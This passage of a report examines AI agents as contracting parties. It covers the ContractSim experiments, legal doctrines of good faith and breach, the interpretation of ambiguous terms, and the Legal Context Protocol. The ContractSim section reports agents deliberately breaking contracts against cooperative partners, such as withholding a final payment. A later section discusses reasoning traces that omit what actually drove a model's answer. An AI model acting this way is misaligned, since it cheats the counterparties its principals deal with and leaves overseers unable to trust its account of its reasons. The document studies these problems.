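Hoppe and Schmitz ran their experiment years earlier in another laboratory, with a different interface. Their participants earned real money for themselves, whereas the AI agents represented companies. A purchasing manager who has to justify a price to her boss might bargain more like the agents did, so part of the gap may come from acting for a company instead of oneself. Removing the profit instruction doesn't settle this, because the agents were still acting as a company's sales or purchasing agent.

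The games were also simple. Each deal happened once, with no conversation, and one side named a price that the other could only accept or reject. Most suppliers hope for another order, and Yao and colleagues say that renegotiable contracts might be useful again in lasting relationships or with richer bargaining. The result applies best to a one-time purchase from a stranger, where neither company expects future business.

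The study also did not test an AI agent against a person. A buyer's agent might offer a human seller more if it predicted that she would reject an insulting price. If it didn't offer more, a seller who had relied on the contract would bear the cost of the work.

Even with these limits, the study gives good reason to doubt that a renegotiable option copied from a contract between people will protect an investment in a contract between AI agents. Even between people, the term leaves the buyer free to make a low offer. If Hoppe and Schmitz are right, it protected investments because people expected a low offer to cause offense, and these agents neither took offense nor expected it.

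### Cheaper drafting

A more detailed contract could solve the problem if a court could check whether the vendor had adapted the unit. The contract might set a price of $15,000 for an adapted unit and $5,000 for a standard one. The vendor would then make $7,000 by doing the work and $5,000 by not doing it, and the aquarium couldn't force the price down afterwards.

AI agents may make detailed contracts much cheaper. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) write that agents could negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the costs of using markets shape how firms organize themselves. Shahidi and colleagues also expect the cost of enforcing commitments to collapse, but they don't predict that contracts will become complete.

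Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, thinks AI might fulfill "the old dream of near-complete contracting" if it could minimize the cost of drafting, though he doubts this will happen soon.

His discussion draws on *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025), which presents a mathematical model of contracts that reward different levels of performance. The model separates the cost of planning and drafting a contract from the later cost of proving what happened. If there is any drafting cost, however small, the best contract distinguishes only a limited number of performance levels, each covering a range of conduct that the contract treats as the same. The cost of proof alone doesn't have this effect, even when it is large.

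Drafting costs limit how detailed a contract gets, because each added performance level is worth less than the last. Suppose the buyer is considering a new level halfway between two existing ones. If those two were half as far apart, the new level would cost about a quarter as much to draft, because there would be fewer kinds of conduct to tell apart, but it would bring only about an eighth of the benefit. The benefit shrinks faster than the cost as the levels get closer together, so eventually another level isn't worth adding.

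Cheaper drafting allows more levels before this happens. In the model, halving the drafting cost roughly doubles the maximum number of levels when that maximum is large, but it stays finite. The amount of money at stake doesn't by itself change the maximum, which may help explain why billion-dollar contracts still contain phrases such as "best efforts".

AI agents could plausibly make contracts much more detailed, though not complete, but that wouldn't help the vendor. Corrao and colleagues assume that the parties can obtain evidence to distinguish any two actions if they pay for it, whereas no court can verify the vendor's work in the aquarium game. The agents could write the two-price clause in seconds, but if the vendor asked for $15,000 and the aquarium insisted that the unit was standard, a judge couldn't tell who was right.

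Better monitoring could help where cheaper drafting can't. If an agent collected photographs and sensor readings that showed whether the unit fitted the tank wall, a court might be able to verify the work and enforce the clause. Monitoring is more likely to help with physical facts than with matters such as whether an engineer took enough care over a design.

Rinehart doubts that data logs or a model's explanations would meet legal standards of proof. He is probably too pessimistic about logs, since businesses already use computer records as evidence in court. But a log from the vendor's own software is less convincing than a reading from a sensor that neither side controls.

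He also suspects that courts would throw out contracts negotiated by AI agents, because US states prohibit non-lawyers from drafting legal documents for others. Courts seem unlikely to do this for an ordinary sale, since section 14 of UETA expressly lets electronic agents form contracts.

Agents would also have to make good use of cheap drafting. Yao and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents wrote their own supplier contracts. The agents agreed on efficient terms when uncertainty was low but often failed to when it was high, which is when detailed clauses would be most useful.

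## ContractSim: agents that break the contracts they sign

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) describes ContractSim, the experiment that Yao and colleagues cite. Two AI agents negotiate a supply contract in ordinary English. Unlike the hold-up games, where the rules held both sides to a binding option, ContractSim lets whoever performs the contract decide each week whether to do what it requires.

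### Eleven weeks of catering

In the main version, a customer wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The customer has $200 and pays in the six odd-numbered weeks. The caterer buys mozzarella, basil and tomatoes and delivers in the five even-numbered weeks. In half of the settings, a pizza is worth $12 to the customer, a pasta $6 and a soup $3. In the other half, they are worth $20, $10 and $5. The caterer doesn't know these values.

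The caterer faces most of the uncertainty. In the most uncertain settings, the price of each ingredient is equally likely to be high or low in any production week. An order of eight units may bring only four, though the caterer pays for all eight. Up to two units of each leftover ingredient spoil. The customer sees only the dishes that arrive. After signing, the two sides can't talk, renegotiate or give refunds.

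One contract from the study prices three dishes at $10, $5 and $3 and requires two of each in every delivery, for a total of $180. The six payments are $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. By week 7 the caterer has received $173 but still owes two deliveries, whose ingredients cost about $24 each at average prices. By week 10 the customer has all its food and still owes $6. At those points, each side would make more money by stopping than by completing the contract.

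### Turning a contract into a test

To measure whether agents keep a contract, the researchers treat it as a test of everything that happens over the eleven weeks. The result, C, is 1 if both sides met every obligation and 0 if either did not. Two strategies comply with the contract if, allowing for bad luck with prices and losses, they pass the test at least 95% of the time:

P(C = 1) ≥ 0.95

A separate AI model converts the English text into prices, quantities, payment dates and a few kinds of backup clause. The researchers checked all the final agreements by hand and found no conversion errors.

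A contract can be incomplete in two ways under this definition. It may allow many different strategies, for example by leaving open how much basil to keep in stock. Or it may require something that turns out to be impossible, such as two pizzas in a week when the mozzarella didn't arrive, without specifying what happens next. Backup clauses, or contingencies, deal with the second problem. They might let the caterer substitute other dishes or make up a shortfall in the next delivery, or let the customer deduct the value of missing dishes from the next payment.

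The researchers also computed the best strategies for several comparison players. A "rational complier" earns as much as it can while keeping the contract, assuming the other side keeps it too. A "rational exploiter" does whatever earns the most against someone who always complies. An exploiting caterer, for example, delivers nothing, because it would have to buy ingredients and the customer pays on schedule anyway. Most of the results below involve a "rational conditional complier", which keeps the contract until it sees the other side violate it, then stops performing for good.

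Compliance may look irrational if stopping pays better, but it can make sense for a party that expects more contracts. Suppose keeping a contract earns $50, breaking it earns $60, and after a breach the two sides never cooperate again and earn nothing. Let R be the payoff from mutual compliance, T the payoff from breaking the contract and P the payoff once cooperation has ended. Compliance is worthwhile if

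δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where δ is the value today of a dollar from the next contract. Here the threshold is 10/60, so the party should comply if that dollar is worth at least 17 cents to it now.

Sajja and Zimmermann also argue that compliance can be rational in a single deal. If an agent sticks to its plans and others can see them, nobody will sign a contract it plans to exploit. But they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out small breaches, because the victim may still be better off than with no deal. The victim's threat to stop performing doesn't deter late breaches either, because by then the victim has little left to withhold. Neither constraint would probably make the customer pay the last $6.

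### What the agents agreed to

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing, three times in each of six settings. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. But 15.1% of the contracts left at least one party worse off than no deal, even assuming both sides complied as the conditional complier does.

Uncertainty caused most of the trouble. In the four settings with little or no uncertainty, all nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In one highly uncertain setting only three pairings did, and in the other, where the customer valued the food more, seven did.

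None of the agents added optional contingencies on their own. When the researchers suggested considering them, the agents wrote more, but the additions did little to make the contracts easier to keep. This weakens the hope that making contracts easier to draft will improve them, because the agents could have added clauses with very little effort and mostly didn't know which ones would help.

The agents also did worse than a simple bargaining program that starts with an extreme demand and gradually concedes. The comparison favors the program because the researchers plotted its best contracts from many runs against averages for the AI pairs. Still, it shows that negotiators could get better deals by keeping their information private.

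### Breaches against cooperative partners

The agents that negotiated these contracts didn't perform them. The researchers gave new agents 180 contracts produced by an optimization program and ran 4,860 games, some of them between two comparison players. So no agent broke a promise it had made itself. A manager who inherits a predecessor's contract may also feel less bound by it, although her company is just as legally bound.

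When the other side was a conditional complier, the AI agents broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games.

| Role and model | Games in which it broke the contract first | Breaches judged deliberate | Average payoff relative to a conditional complier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | +$22.30 |
| Customer, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | +$12.10 |
| Customer, Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | +$3.30 |
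| Caterer, Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 89.3% | +$5.00 |
| Caterer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 50.0% | +$5.70 |
| Caterer, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 27.6% | −$8.30 |

These rates count any violation, however small. GPT-5.6 Sol's customers typically paid on time until all the food had arrived, then withheld the last payment. They met 83% of their payment obligations before any breach by the caterer. One Claude caterer delivered everything it owed until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately stopped delivering.

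Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning to judge whether each breach was deliberate. Averaged across the three models, 93.6% of customers' breaches were deliberate, compared with 55.6% of caterers'. Most of the caterers' other breaches were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients or cash. These figures are rough because the judge made only one pass and belongs to the same family as one of the models it judged, and because 63 of the GPT customers' breaches came with no usable reasoning.

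The breach rate stayed about the same when the chance of being able to satisfy the contract rose from 55% to 95%, and adding contingencies made no difference. This fits the finding that most breaches were deliberate. For example, a customer with money in its account can always pay, even if the caterer has problems with its basil supply.

The agents usually stopped performing when the other side cheated. They did so in 89.5% to 100% of the games against an exploiter where they had the chance, although Claude caterers lost an average of $19.60 before stopping.

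The researchers also ran the same game as a hotel-cleaning contract, with every sum multiplied by 100, and as an AI-hosting contract, with every sum multiplied by 1,000. In a highly uncertain setting, with results pooled across roles and opponents, the rate at which Claude was first to break the contract rose from 32.0% in catering to 43.8% in cleaning and 56.7% in hosting. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 58.0% to 63.1% and 70.2%, while Gemini's barely changed. The larger sums may have led the agents to breach more often, but the change of business could also explain the increases.

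Adding a sentence to the agents' instructions sharply reduced breach rates, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. One version told agents to avoid breaking the contract unless the other side did so first. Another told them that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they breached. Profits fell too, because much of the agents' earlier advantage had come from breaking contracts. Customers ended up with about as much as the conditional complier, and caterers with substantially less.

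### What good faith adds

A customer that withholds a payment breaks an express term, and the caterer can sue the company behind the agent without proving a bad motive. The duty of good faith also applies. For sales of goods, it comes from section 1-304 of the Uniform Commercial Code, and for contracts in general, from section 205 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law. Eisenberg (2018), in *Foundational Principles of Contract Law*, writes that the principle is settled but its meaning is complex.

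Keeping the last $6 after eating the food is hard to reconcile with fair dealing, but the duty of good faith gives the caterer no extra claim. The official comment to section 1-304, which *Okla. Stat. tit. 12A § 1-304* reproduces, says that the section doesn't support an independent lawsuit. Farnsworth's *Ten Questions About Good Faith and Fair Dealing* describes courts limiting the duty in the same way.

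Good faith matters more when a party stays within the words of a contract but defeats its purpose. The catering contract lets the customer deduct the value of missing dishes from the next payment, up to the full payment. If this were the only penalty for a single short delivery, the caterer could deliver nothing in week 8 and save about $24 in ingredients. The missing food would be worth $36 at the contract's prices, but the caterer would lose only $1, because that is the entire next payment.

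ContractSim would count that as compliance. The actual contract prevents it with another clause, which requires the caterer to supply the missing dishes later. The researchers left out contracts that had the deduction but not this clause, because some of them left a party worse off than having no deal.

A judge could use the duty of good faith to close the loophole. Feinman (2014) notes that section 205 doesn't specify what the duty requires, but its official comment gives examples. One, according to Miller Law, is "evasion of the spirit of the bargain", which describes the skipped delivery well. Under the same comment, conduct can violate the duty even if the person believes it is justified. The judge can therefore ask how a reasonable caterer would have behaved, without working out what the caterer's agent believed or whether it can believe anything.

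Farnsworth writes that courts often ask whether a party made a "legitimate business judgment". An AI agent trying to maximize profit can give a business reason for almost anything, including the skipped delivery. The judge would have to decide whether the reason was legitimate, and saving $24 probably wouldn't be enough.

The planning failures are less clear. Under the Code, a caterer that misjudged its tomato order was careless at worst, like a pump supplier that shipped late because of a scheduling error. The *Restatement*'s examples, as summarized on the legal site Mondaq, include a lack of diligence, which might cover a caterer that hardly planned at all. The customer can normally claim for the missing food in either case.

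### Could the breaches be efficient?

Some economists and judges think that breaking a contract is sometimes the right choice. Under the theory of efficient breach, often associated with the American judge Richard Posner, a party should break a contract if it gains more than the other side loses and compensates the other side in full. Suppose a customer has paid a caterer $10 for a pizza that the customer values at $12, and a cheese shortage then raises the cost of making it to $30. If the caterer pays the customer $12 instead of making the pizza, the customer loses nothing and the caterer saves $18. American courts allow for this, because they normally award the same damages whether or not a breach was deliberate.

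Withholding a payment fails this test because the customer gains exactly what the caterer loses, and so would have no gain left after compensating the caterer. Customers in ContractSim had no obligation except to pay, so none of their deliberate breaches were efficient. Posner distinguished efficient breach from opportunistic breach, in which one party takes advantage of the other having already performed, as a customer does when it keeps the last payment.

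A caterer that stops in week 8 because it has only $7 left to collect saves less on food than the customer loses. In the setting of the contract described earlier, each delivery is worth $70 to the customer. The caterer would spend only $64 on ingredients, even at the highest prices and ordering double to be sure of having enough.

When the customer values the food less, some deliveries may not be worth making. In those settings, a soup is worth $3, while a tomato costs $2 or $3 and up to half the order may go missing. But an efficient breach would still require the caterer to compensate the customer, and agents can't do that because the game doesn't allow refunds.

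A real company would face a claim for damages, which might make its agent more careful. That threat is weak for a $6 debt, because suing would cost the caterer more than it could recover. A company whose agent withheld the last small payment on thousands of contracts could make a lot of money before anyone took it to court.

### The term that nobody wrote

For this stage, the researchers instructed each agent to perform the contract in a way that maximized its profit or utility. They also told customers that a payment could be any whole-dollar amount, "including $0". An agent might reasonably have taken this as permission not to pay.

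The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show that the agents were less trustworthy than people. Students given the same instructions in a laboratory might also keep the last $6. Removing the profit instruction made no difference to sellers' investment choices in the hold-up games, but Sajja and Zimmermann only added sentences to theirs and didn't try removing it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the agents being dishonest. They compare an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract, and argue that people fill the gaps in such contracts with terms from outside them. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for each box it moves across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't take vases into account.

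A person who is paid by the box walks around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe her common sense as knowledge of what her community will punish. Courts and customs supply the missing term, and she and her employer can both roughly predict it.

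"Maximize profit" is incomplete in the same way, because it leaves out "keep your promises". A purchasing manager with that goal would normally understand that her boss also expects her to pay the bills. Breaches fell when the instructions stated this expectation, which suggests that the agents could follow it but often didn't infer it themselves. The missing instruction can't be the whole explanation, since customers with the same basic instructions broke contracts in 27% to 90% of games. Some models were apparently better than others at inferring what was expected.

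Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on economic research about jobs with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. A fixed salary can work better because it doesn't pull effort away from what the school can't measure. In ContractSim, profit is much easier to measure than whether an agent honors the spirit of a deal. On this view, giving an agent a less aggressive profit goal might work better for a company than adding a long list of exceptions.

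Another idea is to give the agent a share in everything its work affects, which economists call selling the firm to the agent. A purchasing agent that counted lost suppliers and damaged goodwill as costs would have its own reason to pay the last $6. But someone would have to put a value on that goodwill, and the value would be low for a supplier the company never expected to use again.

The missing term can't be "never break a contract". In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, if the boxes held medical equipment that injured patients urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase. A caterer facing the $30 pizza should likewise call the customer and offer money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would consider wrong in a particular situation, and to count that against an action, rather than have a fixed set of values programmed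 in.

In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), Stańczak, Meade, Hadfield and colleagues apply the argument to language models. Developers often train these models by asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the model for producing the preferred kind. Stańczak and colleagues treat this reward as an incomplete contract between developer and model, because it reflects people's values only in the situations they judged. For example, a model rewarded for helpfulness may learn to write long answers. The researchers suggest drawing on social norms, economics and law to fill the gaps, but leave the technical details to later work.

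This may help explain ContractSim's results. People who compare single answers can teach a model to sound honest and polite, but they are less likely to see what it does in the eleventh week of a catering contract, when it has received what it bargained for and still has to pay.

A company can write the missing term into its agent's instructions, and ContractSim suggests that this prevents most breaches. It could also let software carry out the contract automatically. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) found that this can improve cooperation. But neither would stop a caterer from skipping the week-8 delivery if the contract allowed it for $1. The caterer would still be keeping the contract, so an instruction not to break it wouldn't apply.

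## An ambiguous deal with no human negotiator to question

In ContractSim, an AI model turned each English contract into numbers before the researchers scored an agent's conduct. A judge has to work from the English, so in the pump deal she would have to decide whether "delivery in ten days" refers to shipment or arrival. The supplier kept its promise if the phrase refers to shipment, but if it refers to arrival, the supplier broke its promise and may have to pay for the time the assembly line stood idle.

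### What a judge would consult

If two people had made this deal and its meaning was still unclear from the rest of the contract, past orders and trade custom, the judge might consider the negotiations and let the lawyers question whoever chose the words. The purchasing manager might testify that she had told the supplier's salesman on the phone that her production line would run out of parts on the eleventh day. If the judge believed her, the buyer would probably win, because the salesman had reason to know what she meant.

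In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* (June 2026), Hoffman asked what evidence of an ambiguous term's meaning remains when both negotiators are AI agents. The messages survive, but nobody can testify about what the words meant. If this was the companies' first deal, they have no earlier orders to consult either. Trade custom remains, but it may be a weaker guide than the statutes assume. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, whose research Arbel and Hoffman cite, found reason to doubt that consistent customs exist even in close-knit merchant communities.

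When the evidence doesn't settle what a contract means, judges have tie-breaking rules. The party claiming a breach normally has to prove it, so the buyer would lose if the two readings were equally good. Judges can also read unclear words against the party that drafted them, a rule called *contra proferentem*. This rule works for the supplier's standard terms, because the supplier's lawyers could have written them more clearly, but less well for a phrase that two agents wrote together over several messages.

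### Two ships named *Peerless*

In the English case of *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyer meant the October ship and the seller meant the December one, and the buyer refused the December cotton. The court ruled for the buyer without giving reasons. Lawyers usually take the case to mean that no contract exists if the parties understood an important term differently and neither had the better claim to be right.

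Hoffman teaches *Raffles* as a freak coincidence, but he thinks cases like it could become ordinary. He considers a more optimistic view, based on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of judges to writers of a chain novel, who each add a chapter that fits the ones before. On this view, judges construct a contract's meaning more than they recover it, so they can interpret it without anyone's testimony. Hoffman objects that a chain novel needs earlier chapters. Two agents that close one deal overnight, on vague instructions and with no shared history, give a judge very little to fit her interpretation to.

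This worry seems strongest for new kinds of goods and services. Companies have long bought machined parts, and language models learned English from people, so both agents probably used "delivery" in an ordinary sense. The deal is still ambiguous because the word has two ordinary senses.

The buyer is better off if the judge doesn't follow *Raffles*. If there was no contract, the buyer would probably still owe the reasonable value of the parts it kept, and it would have no claim for late delivery. A judge would also be reluctant to undo a purchase after the buyer had built the parts into pumps, so she would probably look hard for a reason to prefer one reading.

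### What the agent did and why

The lawyers might look for that reason in the agents' logs. Hoffman points out that a log can contain two kinds of record. A provenance record covers the agent's instructions, its authority, the tools it used and the commitments it made, with times and digital signatures. The companies building systems for AI commerce have spent the past year on this, and he thinks they have nearly solved it. A fidelity record would be a trustworthy account of why the agent acted as it did. He isn't sure one exists for most of today's models.

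Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The buyer's log might contain "Ten days gets the parts to the line before stock runs out, so accept", which would suggest that the agent took the phrase to mean arrival. But the written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Arbel and Hoffman cite. They planted hints in questions and checked whether models that relied on a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. In most settings, the models did so less than 20% of the time. Hoffman puts the figure at about a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

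That model came out in early 2025, and newer ones may give fuller accounts. Hoffman warns against assuming that they will, because incentives can also push reasoning out of the visible text. He mentions separate research that found models have a real but limited and unreliable ability to report their own internal states.

The hint experiments are mainly about omissions, so a judge should treat a factor's absence from a log as only weak evidence that it played no part. An incriminating entry is better evidence. When the buyer's agent wrote that the supplier had probably dropped a zero from the $40 price, the warning was in the log before the agent accepted, whatever else influenced its decision. Similarly, among the breaches in ContractSim, an agent that wrote that it would withhold a payment and then did so is a fairly clear case, while one that wrote only about a shortage of tomatoes is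 less clear.

Lawyers could also question the agent after the dispute began. Hoffman's objection is stronger here than it is for the log, which stays the same, because the model would generate a new explanation when asked and might give a different one the next day. A human witness may also misremember or lie, but she was present at the negotiation.

The reason for an act can matter a great deal in a dispute about good faith or mistake, but it is of limited use in deciding what "ten days" means. Even a perfect account of the buyer's agent's reasoning would show only how one side understood the phrase. The buyer would still have to show that the supplier shared that understanding or should have known about it.

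### A clause to keep the reasoning out

Hoffman drafted a contract clause that would make most of this evidence irrelevant. It extends an ordinary merger clause, in which the parties agree that the written contract is their complete agreement. Hoffman's version excludes all prompts, logs and reasoning traces from the contract. The parties accept that any account of why an agent agreed to a term may not reflect the real basis for its conduct, and they give up claims that depend on such an account. The signed order is conclusive evidence of the terms, and neither side can demand the other's logs to interpret those terms.

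There are five exceptions. A party can still use the material:

- to prove fraud, or that someone deliberately made an agent produce or hide a record;
- to show whether the order is genuine and complete;
- to settle a dispute about whether an agent had authority;
- to argue that the contract is invalid on grounds the parties can't waive, such as illegality or unconscionability;
- to comply with a court order that the judge refuses to limit.

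The exception for authority is large. For example, it would admit the prompts and logs in Hoffman and McCormack's scenario of 12,000 weekend purchases, because the company there disputes its agent's authority.

The list doesn't include mistake, which could hurt the supplier that quoted $4. Its best evidence is the buyer's log, but a claim based on that log would depend on an account of why the buyer's agent accepted the price. The exception for fraud probably wouldn't help, because the buyer's agent only kept quiet about the error, which usually isn't fraud. A company whose agent often makes pricing errors should be wary of agreeing to the clause.

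The clause applies less broadly to disputes over performance. It covers accounts of why an agent proposed or accepted a term, and the use of logs to interpret the contract. If the supplier's agent withheld the parts to press for early payment, the buyer could argue that the clause still allows the log to be used to show bad faith.

### Recovering a hidden term

With the logs excluded, the judge still has the rest of the contract. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment, language models used the rest of the contract to recover most of the hidden terms.

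One of Arbel and Hoffman's three main contracts was between the rapper Polo G and a talent agency that had booked him for a European tour. One sentence gave the agency its commission even if a show didn't take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was to blame. Arbel and Hoffman removed that sentence and invented a dispute in which the artist slips, falls and cancels. Readers could still see another section, which said that cancellation does not affect the right to commission. They had to choose among four answers about whether the agency was still entitled to its commission. Only 32% of lay readers chose correctly, compared with more than 90% for the leading models.

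A contract between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company was harder for the models. A hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for bottles it had made based on the tea company's forecast. The models did about as well as lay readers, and lawyers did worse. Many lawyers answered that only signed purchase orders counted, which is a sensible guess and probably the industry norm. Of the 84 model runs that got the main answer right, none correctly answered a follow-up question about the price. Most picked the price printed elsewhere in the contract.

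The participants were 465 lay readers, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six models. The lawyers' lead over the lay readers was small enough to be due to chance.

Models might score well because they know how such contracts usually go, while learning little from the contract they were given. To test this, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote each contract to favor the other side. They also asked the models to answer from the contract's title alone, and they ran a similar test on 119 recent contracts from US securities filings.

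| Readers and material | Correct answers (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Lay readers, three contracts | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges, three contracts | 59% |
| Models, three contracts | 88% |
| Models, contracts rewritten to favor the other side | 60% |
| Models, title only | 68% |
| Models, 119 recent contracts | 87% |
| Models, recent contracts with a standard hidden term | 94% |
| Models, recent contracts with an unusual hidden term | 60% |

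Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to general knowledge and a third to the particular contract. Removing the text didn't reduce accuracy for the bottle contract or a lawyer's fee agreement, but accuracy fell almost to chance for Polo G's contract. The two models with published training dates can't have memorized most of the 119 recent contracts, and they were right 91% and 88% of the time on contracts filed after those dates.

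The result for unusual terms matters most to a party that bargained for something other than the standard term. A reader who only recited the standard term would get nearly all of these wrong, so the models' 60% accuracy shows that they learned something from the text, but they were still wrong in two cases out of five. Arbel and Hoffman call this evidence suggestive because a model had sorted the terms into standard and unusual. They also note that 60% is higher than any human group's score, though the people had answered questions about other contracts.

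Consulting several models helps less than one might hope. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and on two of them they all chose the same wrong answer.

Arbel and Hoffman want judges to treat a model's prediction as evidence that both sides can contest. A lawyer who relied on a prediction would have to disclose the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, and the other side could run its own test. The parties could also name a model in the contract, in what Arbel and Hoffman call a choice-of-model clause, so that neither could shop for a favorable one after a dispute began.

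Companies with such a clause would have good reason to run the draft through the chosen model before signing. Two AI agents could do this for almost nothing, and the check might have exposed the problem with "ten days" before the supplier packed the parts. But an agent might keep quiet about the model's reading, either because it liked the reading or because it disliked it and raising the point could lose it the deal. Arbel and Hoffman accept that a judge would then have to work out why the agent had kept quiet.

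Their method provides little evidence about cases where the parties disagreed or would have disagreed. If the buyer needed the parts to arrive in ten days and the supplier could only promise to ship them by then, a model might pick the more natural reading of the deadline, but the two sides would never have agreed on it.

### When no person wrote the terms

A larger problem is that people wrote all the contracts in the main experiment. Arbel and Hoffman call such a text "a fossil record of the deal", left by people who traded one term against another. A contract between AI agents may not contain such a record.

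If the experiment were repeated on contracts that AI agents had negotiated, models might score very well, since they would be predicting what other models write. But a high score wouldn't show that the principals wanted the hidden term. In Gervais and Nay's 100 negotiations, the final agreements contained terms that weren't in the prompts. The method may still work for the supplier's standard terms if human lawyers wrote them, though those terms reflect what the supplier wanted more than any trade-off between the two companies.

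Arbel and Hoffman suggest that judges might instead look for intent in the instructions the principals gave their agents. The prompt would become "the new parol evidence", meaning evidence from outside the written contract, such as the negotiations. They don't claim to have worked out the doctrine.

An agent's prompt can help show what its company wanted, because a person usually wrote it for a purpose. If the pump company had told its agent that the parts must be on the line within ten days, its intention would be clear. But the supplier never saw that prompt, and its own prompt might have told its agent to quote ten days to dispatch. Reading both prompts would then give the judge clear proof that the companies meant different things, like the parties in *Raffles*, who each had a different ship in mind. Prompts would be more useful if they agreed, or if an agent had passed its instructions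 on to the other side.

Companies would also start writing prompts with a future judge in mind. Hoffman's draft clause would avoid this by excluding prompts as evidence of what the terms mean. That would leave a judge with little other evidence, so the parties would have to decide whether this worries them more than having a judge read their private instructions.

### Contracts that fill their own gaps

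Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett proposed a different solution in *Self-Driving Contracts*, which predates ChatGPT and which Hoffman discusses. The parties agree on a broad objective, and a program turns it into specific terms when it is time to perform. The pump company and its supplier might agree that parts should arrive before stock runs out, at the lowest shipping cost. Each week the program would check the stock and set a delivery date. A judge would not have to interpret a vague phrase, because the program would already have replaced it with a date.

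Hoffman objects that Casey and Niblett had deterministic programs in mind, like those in *Quoine*. A language model might set a different date on a second run.

This is less of a problem if both companies agreed in advance to accept whatever date the program produced. They would then need only a record of the date. Being able to rerun the program matters more if one side suspects that it malfunctioned or that the other side fed it false stock figures.

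A more basic difference is that the parties to Casey and Niblett's self-driving contract share one program with one objective, whereas in the overnight deal the pump company and its supplier each had an agent working for its own side. Neither agent's reading of "ten days" therefore has any authority over the other company.

### The Legal Context Protocol

Some disputes are about which words the parties agreed to rather than what the words mean. A supplier might change the standard terms on its website after a sale, then claim the new version applied to that sale. On June 24, 2026, the American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard meant to address this problem.

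The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a way to record which terms applied to a payment. The seller puts its terms where an agent can find them and provides a cryptographic fingerprint of them. The fingerprint is a string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even a comma produces a different string. Before paying, the buyer's agent downloads the terms, calculates the fingerprint itself and checks that the two match. The payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its copy and compare it with the one in the payment record.

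In April, the American Arbitration Association had listed four questions that a system of trust for AI commerce has to answer: who is behind an action, on whose behalf they are acting, what the parties agreed to and on what terms, and how much authority the agent had. The protocol answers the third. *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026), which reproduces the launch press release, distinguishes the protocol from payment systems, which record what someone paid, and identity systems, which record who acted. The parties can also use the protocol to record which law governs the deal and where they will take disputes.

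In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, its then president, Bridget McCormack, explained that the protocol doesn't address mistakes by AI models, and that the parties may still disagree about performance or an agent's authority. The association also states that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. The protocol doesn't resolve ambiguous terms either. A fingerprint of the contract in *Raffles* would have proved that the cotton was to come on the *Peerless*, but not which of the two ships of that name each merchant meant.

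The fingerprint would be more useful to the pump company in the dispute over the clause that lets the supplier double the price. Either side could use it to prove whether the clause was in the terms the buyer's agent accepted. But the pump company buys on credit and pays thirty days after delivery. For the fingerprint to be useful in a sale like this, it would have to be in the order record, not only the payment record.

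Adopting the protocol doesn't guarantee even this much. The Legal Context Protocol's pre-launch draft, *The Standard*, requires only a small file on the company's website that gives the address of its terms. The fingerprint is optional. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, describes the launched version the same way. At the lowest of the protocol's four levels, an agent agrees to the terms by making the purchase, and there is no fingerprint to reveal a later change. Higher levels add the fingerprint, then a digital signature, then links to services such as arbitration.

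In September, PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) described the protocol as a standard that halts riskier choices until a person approves them. According to the American Arbitration Association's launch article, the protocol doesn't slow or block a deal, so any pause would presumably come from the software that uses it.

There seems to be no public count of the businesses using the protocol. Seventeen organizations, including Google, IBM, Circle and Wayfair, joined as founding contributors, but they may not all use it. Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years* reported that McCormack, who had championed the project, was due to step down on October 2.

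Four Pillars expects better-than-average adoption but doubts it will become widespread without help from the largest companies in AI commerce. Publishing the file costs almost nothing, but it is voluntary and helps only in the rare transaction that ends in a dispute. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which lead some of the main protocols for AI commerce and payments, were not founding contributors, and they could add fingerprints to their own systems instead. Four Pillars may hold tokens connected with the blockchain companies involved, which would give it a reason to be optimistic and makes its doubts more persuasive than its praise.

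## The DAO: a contract that was only code

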